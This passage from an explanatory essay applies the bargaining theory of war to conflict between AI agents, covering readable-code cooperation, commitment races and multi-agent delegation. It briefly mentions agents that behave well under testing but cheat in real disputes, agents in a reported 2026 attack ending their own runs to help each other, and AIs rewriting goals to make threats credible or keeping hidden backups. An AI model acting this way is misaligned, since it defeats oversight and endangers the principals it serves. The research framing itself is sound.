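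Better information would not help, since B already knows everything. A believable promise would remove the problem, for instance if a third party could force A to honour the even split. A smaller shift in power would also remove it, because if B's later chance of winning were 0.25 or more, B could accept peace even if A dictated the later terms. Fearon points out that a rising state may therefore want to give up some of its new strength, and that European powers once did something similar by letting rivals make gains to match their own.

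Fearon's main historical example is Germany's fear of Russia's growing army before 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could easily have broken that promise. Fearon thinks this fear, alongside German leaders' misjudgement of what Russia and Britain would do, made them more willing to run risks, but he does not think the fear caused the war by itself.

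The same difficulty arises when the disputed object is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. AI systems could face the same problem with computing power, because a system that gives up chips to settle one dispute will be weaker in the next. But chips can be handed over a few at a time, and Fearon finds that this kind of war occurs only if even the smallest possible concession would sharply change the balance of power. Giving up a mountain pass is more likely to do that than giving up a few racks of processors.

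A promise not to attack also isn't credible when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose again that a single prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10. A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first, but only 0.4 if B did. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 70 − 10 = 60, and B only if it gets at least 60 − 10 = 50. No split of 100 satisfies both, so each has reason to attack whatever they agree. In general, this happens when the advantage of going first, here 30, exceeds the total cost of fighting, here 20.

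Players could cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a cheated player could retaliate in later rounds. Fearon compares a first-strike advantage to a standoff between two gunslingers, where the one who trusts too much may not live to retaliate. He doubts that leaders often face a case this extreme. Even in July 1914, they did not reason that one side would attack no matter what the diplomats agreed. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the bargaining range and leaves less room for error.

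### Prizes that the two sides cannot divide

Two countries may both want a holy site that neither will share, or two princes may want the same throne. If A takes the whole prize, B gets nothing by accepting this and 30 by fighting, so B fights. To avoid the fight, A could keep the prize and pay B between 30 and 50. Fearon notes that princes once bought and sold land freely, and that the United States bought Alaska from Russia.

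If payment is ruled out, the two sides could draw lots, with A given a 60% chance of winning. A would then expect 60 and B would expect 40, each 10 more than from fighting. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing and could still expect 30 from fighting, so the lottery works only if both sides have bound themselves to accept the result. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses the holy site example to make this point about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

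Fearon considers indivisibility a logical possibility but a weak explanation of real wars, because most disputes involve several issues that the parties could trade against one another. When the parties don't make such trades, the reason is usually political. Nobody in 1870 suggested that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, because no country would have accepted it.

If the parties had no way to share, pay each other or draw lots, the only peaceful outcomes would give everything to one side, and the other would prefer to fight. No available outcome would be better for both than fighting, so the fight would lie on the Pareto frontier and would not count as a conflict in the sense used here.

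### Demands that add up to more than the prize

Fearon assumes that two rational sides will find a workable deal if one exists. Clifton drops this assumption. Even with no secrets and perfectly reliable promises, A and B may each commit to a share before learning what the other has committed to.

In the original example, where A wins a fight with probability 0.6, the bargaining range gives A between 50 and 70. Suppose each side instructs its agent to be either tough or modest, and neither can change the instruction once talks begin. A's tough agent insists on 68, and B's insists on 48. A modest agent accepts whatever a tough one demands, and two modest agents settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. If both are tough, their demands add up to 116 and they fight. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

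| | B is modest | B is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **A is modest** | 60, 40 | 52, 48 |
| **A is tough** | 68, 32 | 50, 30 |

A gains 8 by being tough if B is modest and loses 2 if B is tough, so A should be tough unless it thinks B is at least 80% likely to be tough. The same holds for B. If each thinks the other is equally likely to be tough or modest, both will be tough and they will fight, although each of the three peaceful outcomes would have been better for both.

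This is the game of Chicken again. Both sides already know each other's strength and the costs of fighting, so better information about these would not help. They don't know what the other will demand. More reliable promises might make things worse, because an agent that could still back down after seeing that the demands clash would avoid the fight. Clifton calls this cause of conflict miscoordination, though here the two sides want different things.

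A promise would be safer with a fallback, in which the two sides agree in advance to resolve any clash between their demands in a less destructive way than fighting. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a scheme of this kind that leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. In the example, A would then get at least 52 after a clash, and B at least 32. This result depends on assumptions that, according to the agenda, researchers have yet to relax or fully understand. Making clashes less destructive also gives each side less reason to make modest demands, so the scheme might reduce the damage from clashes without making them rarer.

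### Different ideas of a fair deal

Agents may also make incompatible demands because they follow different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this *normative disagreement*. Its simplest example is a game with two ways to cooperate. Suppose two companies, A and B, can work together on either of two projects. The first project gives A a payoff of 4 and B a payoff of 1, and the second gives each of them 2. If they choose different projects, neither gets anything.

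A can defend the first project because it produces the larger total, 5 against 4. B can defend the second because it gives both sides the same payoff and leaves the worse-off side with more. A third party might suggest tossing a coin, which would give A 3 and B 1.5 on average. The coin toss maximizes the product of the two average payoffs, a standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash. Because each option has a reasonable principle behind it, the talks can fail even if neither company is greedy.

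The problem is much easier when the game is symmetric. If one project gave A a payoff of 3 and B a payoff of 2, and the other did the reverse, a coin toss between them would give each side 2.5 on average and would be the right choice by every impartial standard.

Stastny and colleagues used methods known to produce cooperation to train small learning programs separately, then paired them up. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs usually cooperated. In the lopsided games, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same standard of fairness and much worse when they had learned different ones. In a game about collecting coins, one program treated the other's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

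Each program had exact information about the other's payoffs, so hidden information can't explain the failures. Promises would help only after the two sides had agreed on which standard to promise to follow. The researchers instead gave each program a list of acceptable standards and had it switch when it detected the other following a different one. In the repeated version of the two-project game, cooperation then failed only when the two lists shared no standard.

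But a flexible agent is at a disadvantage against a stubborn one. If A insists on the larger total while B will accept either standard, they end up with A's favourite project every time. Each company is therefore tempted to send a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents get nothing. The experiments used very simple programs and a handful of standards chosen by the researchers, so they are weak evidence about how often this would happen among agents that can discuss what is fair, though discussion would not remove the temptation to be stubborn.

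### Preferences that favour fighting

*Spite* is a desire for another party to lose, as an end in itself. Suppose it is milder than in the invoice dispute, with A and B each valuing a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to themselves. The bargaining range in the original example still shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63, because each side counts half of the other's losses from a fight as a benefit.

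A deal is still possible, but the two sides have much less room for error. A small secret or a slightly excessive demand may now cause a fight. Better information and believable promises can still help while there are some deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Once spite has eliminated all such deals, the only remedy is to change what the agents want.

Agents that prefer all-or-nothing gambles also have more reason to fight. Suppose A has a project that needs at least 90 of the 100. A share of 60 is useless to it, so it would rather take its 60% chance of winning a fight. The two sides could avoid the fight by drawing lots with the same odds, provided they could make a believable promise to honour the result.

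Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish the other side forever than accept anything but their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would fight as if they had committed to incompatible demands, even though neither had chosen to. Clifton thinks agents are unlikely to have preferences so extreme that they lose nothing by fighting. Weaker versions matter because they make the other causes of conflict worse.

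A fight between two very spiteful agents wastes nothing by the agents' own values, but their principals may see it differently. If the principals were two firms that only wanted money, they would still have lost 20 between them.

### From states to software

Some of these causes should matter less for AI agents. Indivisible prizes are probably the least important, since agents will mostly deal in money, computing time and electricity, which are easy to divide. Two agents that both want a piece of software can often each have a copy. But political control of a territory is still hard to share, even when AI agents do the negotiating.

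Unlike states, commercial agents also have courts to enforce their agreements. If the supplier and customer in the invoice dispute had settled at $5,000, neither could easily have gone back on it. Lawsuits still happen, and Fearon notes that legal scholars explain them much as he explains wars, by each side's private information about the strength of its case. Enforcement is less certain when AI agents sign contracts themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe the law on AI agents' contractual obligations as underdeveloped, especially for agents with little or no human oversight.

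An AI agent might be able to show its intentions more easily than a government can, for instance by letting another agent read its program. Hammond and colleagues caution that much of the work on these new forms of trust is still theoretical. Strength is harder to show, because AI systems are difficult to test and their own developers may not know how they would perform in a conflict nobody has fought before. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chance at 0.6. A will demand at least 70 and B at least 50, so no deal is possible until one of them lowers its estimate. If their evidence is poor, sharing it may not bring their estimates close enough for a deal.

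Shifts in power could be more dangerous with AI than they are between states, because they could happen faster. Russia's army took years to grow before 1914, whereas a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might pull ahead in months. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superhuman AI. It argues that commitment problems, even more than secrets, create a significant risk that a state will attack before its rival builds it.

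That argument holds only if an attack has lasting effects. In the three-period example, one fight settled everything that remained. Suppose instead that it settled only the first two periods, as might happen if bombing a data centre delayed the rival's programme without ending it. B would then expect 90 from the fight and at most 20 in the third period, for a total of at most 110, which is less than the 130 that peace could offer. A government that believed the rival would soon rebuild would have much less reason to strike.

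AI could also either increase or reduce the advantage of striking first. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI may improve cyberattacks faster than defences, which would make it easier to cripple another system before it can respond. But a program with backups in several countries is harder to eliminate than a person. If it is sure to survive the first attack, its rival gains less by attacking early.

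Incompatible demands may become more common as companies give the same fixed instructions to thousands of agents. If two companies each chose too tough a policy, that single choice by each could cause thousands of fights between their agents. But agents built on the same model may well share a standard of fairness, which would make normative disagreement less likely.

Similar agents might even cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*. If the other agent reasons exactly as I do, it will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each of us in the restaurant example, and mutual defection, worth 1, so I should cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound, because my choice does not cause the other agent's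 choice. The argument is also weaker when copies of a model have different instructions, since they may then choose differently.

### What the rational model leaves out

Fearon's theory explains how sensible opponents can end up at war, but it does not predict when they will. Most rivals have secrets and reasons to distrust each other's promises, yet most are at peace at any given time. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon accepts that secrets and the lack of a world government are always present, but answers that his theory can still identify what makes war more likely, such as a larger shift in power relative to the cost of fighting. We can therefore use the theory to look for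 what makes a dispute between AI agents more likely to turn into a fight, but not to estimate how often they will fight.

It also assumes that each side draws the right conclusions from what it knows. If an opponent refuses to back down, a rational leader should suspect that the opponent is stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader had lowered their estimate of the odds of victory for this reason during a crisis, though leaders often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He took this as a sign that limited reasoning might explain more disagreements about strength than secret information does. AI systems that learn from human behaviour could inherit similar faults. For example, people often assume that they must lose whatever the other side gains in a negotiation, and Clifton warns that an AI might fail to correct for such biases.

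Finally, the model assumes that each side is a single actor that bears the losses from its own decisions. Fearon sets aside leaders who gain from a war while others suffer, although he considers them very important in practice. An AI agent is an extreme case, because its principal bears all the losses, and they matter to the agent only if someone has built them into its goal. The bargaining range is only as wide as the total losses from fighting that the negotiators count, so if they count none, almost no range is left. In the invoice dispute, if neither firm had told its agent to count the $3,000 in fees, and both agents expected the arbitrator to split the invoice in half, the supplier's agent would have refused anything below $5,000 and the customer's agent anything above it.

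## Would more intelligent AIs avoid such conflict unaided?

Sensible opponents can end up fighting because they have secrets they dare not reveal and cannot make promises that others will believe. Both problems seem to come from human limitations. A general cannot let the enemy inspect his mind, and a president cannot change what her successor will want, but an AI system might be able to do something close to both. Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, named the optimistic conclusion the *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis*. It holds that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another.

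If more intelligent AIs would avoid such conflict unaided, today's research on the subject is largely wasted effort. Conflict by definition means that the parties miss gains they could have had, so clever agents have a motive to look for a way out and should be better at finding one than today's researchers. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions for such work to matter, one of which is that AGIs would not always avoid costly conflict by themselves.

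Intelligence is only one reason to think the hypothesis might be true. Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* points out that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied. For example, an AI agent's decisions come from code, which another agent may be able to read.

### Programs that read each other

In the restaurant bookings example, mutual cooperation gives each user 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other user gets 0. The users meet only once, so neither can retaliate later. But each now submits a program to make the choice, and each program receives the other's code before choosing.

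A submits this program: "If the other program is identical to me, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If B submits the same one, the two texts match, so both programs cooperate and both users get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. So neither user has a reason to switch.

Game theorists call such a pair a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though Preston McAfee had described this program in 1984. The program works because B can no longer change its own behaviour without changing A's. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if A's program always defects, B can do no better than defect.

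The program is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment that the computer ignores, would make it defect against an otherwise identical copy of itself. Two companies writing their software separately would almost never produce identical text, so their programs would defect even if both companies wanted to cooperate.

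### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program considers what the other program will do, rather than its exact code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the logic proves only true statements, no such proof exists for an opponent that will defect against it, so nobody can exploit the program.

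The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. It seems that this circularity should make both proof searches fail.

They succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of logic can prove that a certain statement is true if it is provable. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so Löb's condition holds. The statement is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

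A real program has to stop searching for proofs eventually. Andrew Critch showed that the result still holds if the programs consider only proofs up to some sufficiently large length, such as a million characters.

### Cooperation by simulation

Another program chooses its move by running its opponent. One version cooperates immediately with a probability of, say, 10%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs would simulate each other for ever if they never cooperated immediately. The 10% chance means that some simulation eventually does, and every program further up the chain copies that choice. The two programs always end up cooperating, after ten runs on average.

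A user who submitted a program that always defects would do worse than one who cooperated, getting 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4 instead of 3.

The simplest version of this method works only for pairs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that with three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each run would then start 1.8 new runs on average, so the simulations would multiply instead of dying out. Researchers have designed other programs that avoid this problem.

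Two companies might also choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that programs using different methods can still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The simulation-based program cooperates with three different proof-based ones, which also cooperate with one another. One of the three needs a small adjustment because it requires evidence that its opponent would defect against a constant defector, and the simulation-based program sometimes cooperates with one. The program that cooperates only with identical copies of itself doesn't cooperate with any of these.

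Some evidence suggests that selection would favour such programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. The researchers chose the eight programs themselves, and with a set of ten, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation.

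Language models can already do part of what this requires. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 84% of the time even after the researchers had replaced every meaningful name in the code with gibberish. Models have improved greatly since then, but the strategies were ordinary Python programs, which are much easier to read than the neural networks that power the models.

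### Letting a rival look inside

An agent that can prove what it will do may also be able to prove how strong it is. Clifton describes a scheme in which two AIs each copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies send back only what the originals need to reach a deal.

This might help when A's strength depends on a secret flaw in B's software. The copies could run in a sealed computer, examine everything, report only that A would win a fight with probability 0.8, and then erase themselves. B would learn that it should make a generous offer, but not where the flaw is.

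### Merging into one system

Two AIs could go further and replace themselves with a single successor whose goal is a compromise between theirs. Some writers call this a *value handshake*. In the basic bargaining example, the successor could take the whole prize of 100 and use 60 for A's aims and 40 for B's, which would leave each side 10 better off than fighting.

Unlike disclosure, a merger would also remove the fear that a rival will grow stronger, because no separate rival would remain. The merged successor would keep the bargain because it wanted to.

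Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI might rewrite its own goals to make its promises more believable, provided others can at least partly observe those goals. But this would make its threats more believable too. An AI might rewrite itself to enjoy revenge, for example, because this would make it dangerous to provoke.

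Both parties to a merger would also have to hand over everything they control. If A kept a hidden backup with its old goals and a few thousand chips, only B would have given up its independence.

### Cooperation between near-copies

Many future disputes may be between agents built on the same model. Superrationality, the argument for cooperating with an opponent that reasons exactly as you do, might then apply.

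The two agents don't have to be identical. Suppose B's agent makes the same choice as A's with probability *s*. If A's agent treats its own choice as evidence about B's, cooperating is worth 3*s* on average and defecting is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when *s* is at least 5/7, or about 71%.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should reason like this. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the case closely resembles *Newcomb's problem*, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The contents are fixed by the time you choose, so taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000. Yet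 people who take only the closed box almost always end up richer. Philosophers who would take both boxes would, for the same reason, defect against their own copy.

The same work studies a way to cooperate that does not depend on settling this. Each agent is told how similar the other agent is to it, and cooperates only if the similarity is high enough. If B sends an agent that would cheat, that agent is less similar to A's, so A's agent won't cooperate with it. This gives even a two-boxer a reason to send a cooperative agent.

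The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that agents built by one company may cooperate readily. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some of the agents ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. But those agents shared a goal, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when two copies work for principals who want opposite things.

### Can anyone prove what a neural network will do?

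The proof-based programs are only a few lines long, but checking them is very hard. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how such programs behave in a form that a computer could verify. This took about 159,000 lines of formal mathematics, most of it written by AI agents over two months. The researchers had to reason about the programs without running them, because the proof searches would have been impractical. With ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

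A few pairings remained undecided. In these, one program cooperates only if its own search fails, so its opponent has to prove that the search will fail. That proof may be longer than the opponent's limit allows.

A large neural network consists of billions of numbers or more, and nobody knows how to state in formal logic what it would mean for such a network to keep a promise, let alone how to prove that it will. Duclaux and colleagues themselves say that much work remains before results about toy programs apply to such systems.

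A sceptic has two good answers. The first is that the network doesn't need to be readable, because it could write a short program, let the other side read it, and give the program control over whatever is in dispute. This might work well for restaurant bookings or a payment, where the program could hold the only key to the account. It would be much harder with an army, because a short program could keep a given set of missiles in their silos but could not show that the country has no others.

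The other answer is that agents may not need certainty. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about one another. In one set of simulations, each program cooperated if it estimated at least an 80% chance that its opponent was worth cooperating with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every program defected. At 48%, every population reached full cooperation. Programs needed complete transparency only if they required certainty before cooperating.

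The outcome depends on which part of the uncertainty remains. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a network from outside may leave this gap, because an agent that can tell a test from a real dispute can behave perfectly in every test and still cheat in the dispute.

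Advanced AIs might build better tools for examining networks, and these could close the gap. Clifton suggests that some limits may remain however ingenious the AIs are. The only way to find out how willing a very complex system is to fight might be to simulate it in many situations, which would take a lot of computing power, and its rival could not be sure that it was simulating the real system.

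### Disclosure has its own dangers

If an agent lets a rival study a full copy of it, the rival can also search that copy for weaknesses. The sealed computer is meant to prevent this, but somebody has to build it, and each side must trust that the other hasn't tampered with it. A single leak could leave an agent worse off than if it had disclosed nothing. And if B won't believe the copies' report that A would win with probability 0.8 unless the report includes the reasons, those reasons may reveal the secret anyway.

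Being able to read another agent's code can be a disadvantage. Suppose B's agent reads the code of A's agent and learns that it will fight unless it gets 68 of the 100. B's agent then does best by accepting 32. If it could not read the code, it could not respond to the threat, and A would have less reason to make one. An agent that expects such threats may therefore refuse to read other agents' code, but then it also cannot cooperate in any way that depends on reading it.

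### Rational programs that do not fit together

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, readable code makes other bargains possible. Suppose A's program will cooperate four times in five and defect the fifth time if B always cooperates, but will always defect otherwise. B gets 2.4 on average by always cooperating and at most 1 by doing anything else, so its best response is to always cooperate, which gives A an average of 3.4.

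B could just as rationally submit the mirror image of that program. If both users submit such programs, neither program finds an opponent that always cooperates, so both always defect and each user gets 1, even though each program would be part of an equilibrium if paired with a different one.

Tennenholtz and others proved general results showing that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes in this way. This only partly supports the super-cooperative hypothesis. Readable code makes possible many outcomes that both sides prefer to fighting, but the agents still have to agree on one. Greater intelligence may not help them do so, because two brilliant agents could each see that the other's proposal is acceptable and still prefer their own.

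### Commitment races

If B will accept whatever A has already committed to, A gains by committing first, and B gains by committing before A does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could push agents to commit before they understand what they are doing.

He argues that an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a threat it believes, unless a reputation for weakness would harm it more than the threatened act. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel therefore wins. If both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

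An agent is first here if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if it commits later in time. Two AIs that have never met could therefore be in a race, each binding itself to a policy because it expects to meet an AI like the other one day.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for.

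Suppose A and B have 100 units of computing power to divide, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If each adopted the standard that suits it better, A would demand 67 and B would demand 50. Each would then see the other as a bully who deserved punishment, even though both were trying to protect themselves and neither standard is unreasonable.

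Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking that would reveal the mistake. All the agents would do better if everyone waited and learned more, but each can gain by committing before the rest. Threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today, but he argues that this may not hold for AIs, because people find it hard to bind themselves to lifelong revenge, whereas an AI might only have to change its code.

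He called these claims weakly held when he published them, and the argument does depend on the agents' psychology. Nobody has a reason to threaten an agent with a firm policy of ignoring threats. But adopting such a policy is also a commitment, and the agent has to decide which demands count as threats and which are fair, which is what the two AGIs in the example disagreed about.

In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) initially argued that an agent can resist influence by making its own commitment before it simulates the other agent. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. This left a more modest claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sets of demands from growing into a disaster. A compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect might also help. So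 might the fallbacks known as safe Pareto improvements, but agents have to adopt these fallbacks before they bind themselves to something worse.

### A threat that fires by mistake

Automated nuclear retaliation is an extreme example of a commitment that makes sense in advance but could be catastrophic afterwards. Firing back would not restore a country's ruined cities, so an attacker might hope that the surviving leaders would hold their fire. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that hope. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership, although by most accounts people still had to take the final step.

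Such a machine responds to what its sensors report, even when they are wrong. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five. He was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

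Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of nuclear attack each year, and a machine that retaliates automatically would cut that to 0.1%. The machine makes the country safer only if its chance of firing by mistake is below 0.9% a year. A careful government could build one that meets this condition and still cause a war that nobody wanted, because the machine could still misfire.

A more capable AI might recognize false alarms better than Petrov did, but it might also have much less time, and an enemy could try to deceive it. Letting it reconsider retaliation also weakens the deterrent, because an attacker may hope to dissuade or confuse it. If it is instead committed to retaliating without reconsidering, nobody can correct its mistakes, and its intelligence can only improve the decisions it makes before that commitment.

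### Able to cooperate, but in time?

Mature AIs may be able to do things that the first dangerous ones cannot. The sceptic has a fairly strong case about mature AIs. With centuries of research behind them, they might well find reliable ways to verify promises and merge their goals, though it is less clear that they would agree on what makes a deal fair.

Clifton's main doubts are about the early period. An AI might be able to start a destructive conflict before it can inspect a rival's workings or design a trustworthy successor. If so, it may be no better than people at solving these problems. Even an AI that knew how to make itself more transparent might delay doing so, because a rival could pull ahead in the meantime. Nuclear weapons also came before some of the safeguards against nuclear war. The United States used them in 1945, but Washington and Moscow had no direct hotline until 1963,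 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed one.

The sceptic can point out that the world got through those eighteen years. Early AIs would only have to be wise enough to agree on a truce until they knew more, without first solving every problem of bargaining. But waiting is much less attractive to a side that is falling behind, since it will have to negotiate from a weaker position later. And a truce does not undo commitments that the AIs, or the governments that built them, have already made.

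Rapid progress could make such conflict less likely or more likely. If AIs did decades of research in months, the tools for cooperation might arrive soon after the means of attack. But the balance of power could change within those months, giving the side losing ground a strong reason to strike.

A proof that ideal programs can cooperate therefore does not show that special work is unnecessary. The methods must also work for systems as opaque as large neural networks, impose a burden that rivals in a hurry will accept, and be ready before the first dispute that could do irreparable harm. The sceptic's case would be stronger if models became steadily more peaceable as they grew more capable, but so far they have not.

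The field's supporters need to show that a dangerous gap is likely and that research done now would shorten it. Suppose AIs become able to cripple a rival's power grid three years before they can verify one another's promises, and each of those years carries a 2% chance of war. The total risk would be about 6%, and research that cut the gap to one year would reduce it to 2%. But the research would not reduce the risk if the AIs would have closed the gap just as quickly without it, or if lessons from ten-line programs did not carry over to the systems that companies build.

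## Is cooperation still a separate problem if every AI does what its principal wants?

Most technical work on AI safety aims at intent alignment, and its success could also make research on conflict between AIs redundant. Hardly any principal wants a pointless conflict, so an AI that does what its principal wants may seem unlikely to get into one.

The restaurant bookings show that cooperation can fail even when every AI does what its principal wants. Both assistants serve their users faithfully. Each books every table in town, and each user ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. A user who watched her assistant would not object to any of its choices. A more loyal assistant would do the same, because the conflict is between the users, and an assistant that faithfully serves one of them takes on that conflict.

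### What would have to change

The users can still escape the dilemma, and it matters which part of the situation they change.

If the town caught every defector, any fine above 2 points, including the earlier fine of 3, would lead both assistants to book one table. If it caught only half of them, a fine of 3 would take 1.5 points from a defector on average, and defecting against a cooperator would still bring 3.5 points, more than the 3 from cooperating. The fine therefore depends on good enforcement, but it lets the assistants keep their goals.

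Letting the assistants read each other's code also leaves their goals unchanged, but it is less certain to work than a fine because it helps only if both make conditional offers.

The users could instead change what the assistants want. Suppose each assistant values a gain to the other user at a fraction *w* of the same gain to its own user. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is still worth 5, so the assistant cooperates if *w* is at least two-thirds. A smaller *w* helps less. If *w* is one half, each assistant prefers to defect against a cooperator (5 against 4.5) and to cooperate with a defector (2.5 against 1.5). This is the game of Chicken, in which one user may well end up with 5 and the other with 0.

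| Change | What each user gets | Do the assistants' goals change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No |
| The town reliably fines defectors 3 | 3 | No |
| Each assistant can read the other's code | 3 if both make conditional offers, otherwise 1 | No |
| Each assistant values both users equally | 3 | Yes |

The fine and the shared code are improvements in cooperation. Whether the last change counts as alignment depends on what the users want. If A and B are friends who care about each other's evening, well-aligned assistants will give weight to both evenings, and the dilemma never arises. If A cares only about her own dinner, an assistant that gives weight to B's is less aligned with her than the one it replaced.

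She also has a reason to get rid of it. If B's assistant is considerate, A gets 3 by sending a considerate one and 5 by sending a selfish one. If B's is selfish, A gets 0 by sending a considerate one and 1 by sending a selfish one. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the users face the same dilemma when they choose their assistants. They could agree to send considerate ones if each could believe the other's promise. Clifton and colleagues point out that helping self-interested principals make believable promises would itself improve the principals' cooperative capabilities.

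### One person with one AI, many people with many AIs

Intent alignment addresses what Critch and Krueger call *single/single delegation*, in which one human stakeholder relies on one AI system. The restaurant bookings involve two people and two systems, so they are a case of *multi/multi delegation*. A company or government can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI to treat it as one person.

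In their account, delegation succeeds only if people understand what the system will do, can tell it what they want, and can regain control if either of these fails. Both restaurant users could meet all three requirements with their own assistants and still get 1 each.

Critch and Krueger also argue for what they call the *multiplicity thesis*, that single/single delegation will soon give way to delegation involving several people, several AI systems, or both. Outsiders will want a share of control over any system powerful enough to affect them. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never discussed this because they didn't expect to succeed. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that see what it can do will try to build their own.

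People might handle the resulting conflicts with ordinary diplomacy and law, without technical solutions prepared in advance. Optimists can cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The First World War is a less encouraging precedent, because commanders had machine guns and mustard gas before they had worked out how such weapons changed a battle.

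Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine half of humanity suddenly thinking a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase. The faster half could do 14 years of thinking in about five days. But to ban a dangerous chemical, they would still have to wait for atmospheric measurements and for the slower half to agree. Giving many people their own brilliant, obedient AI could have a similar effect.

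Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning AI agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. They add that errors people could tolerate in one agent may compound across a network of agents. In 2025, they observed that developers still tested their systems in isolation, where neither problem would show up.

It is hard to dispute that loyal agents can end up in conflict. People disagree much more about how often they would if every principal had a loyal and extremely capable adviser.

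### Would loyal AIs make peace by themselves?

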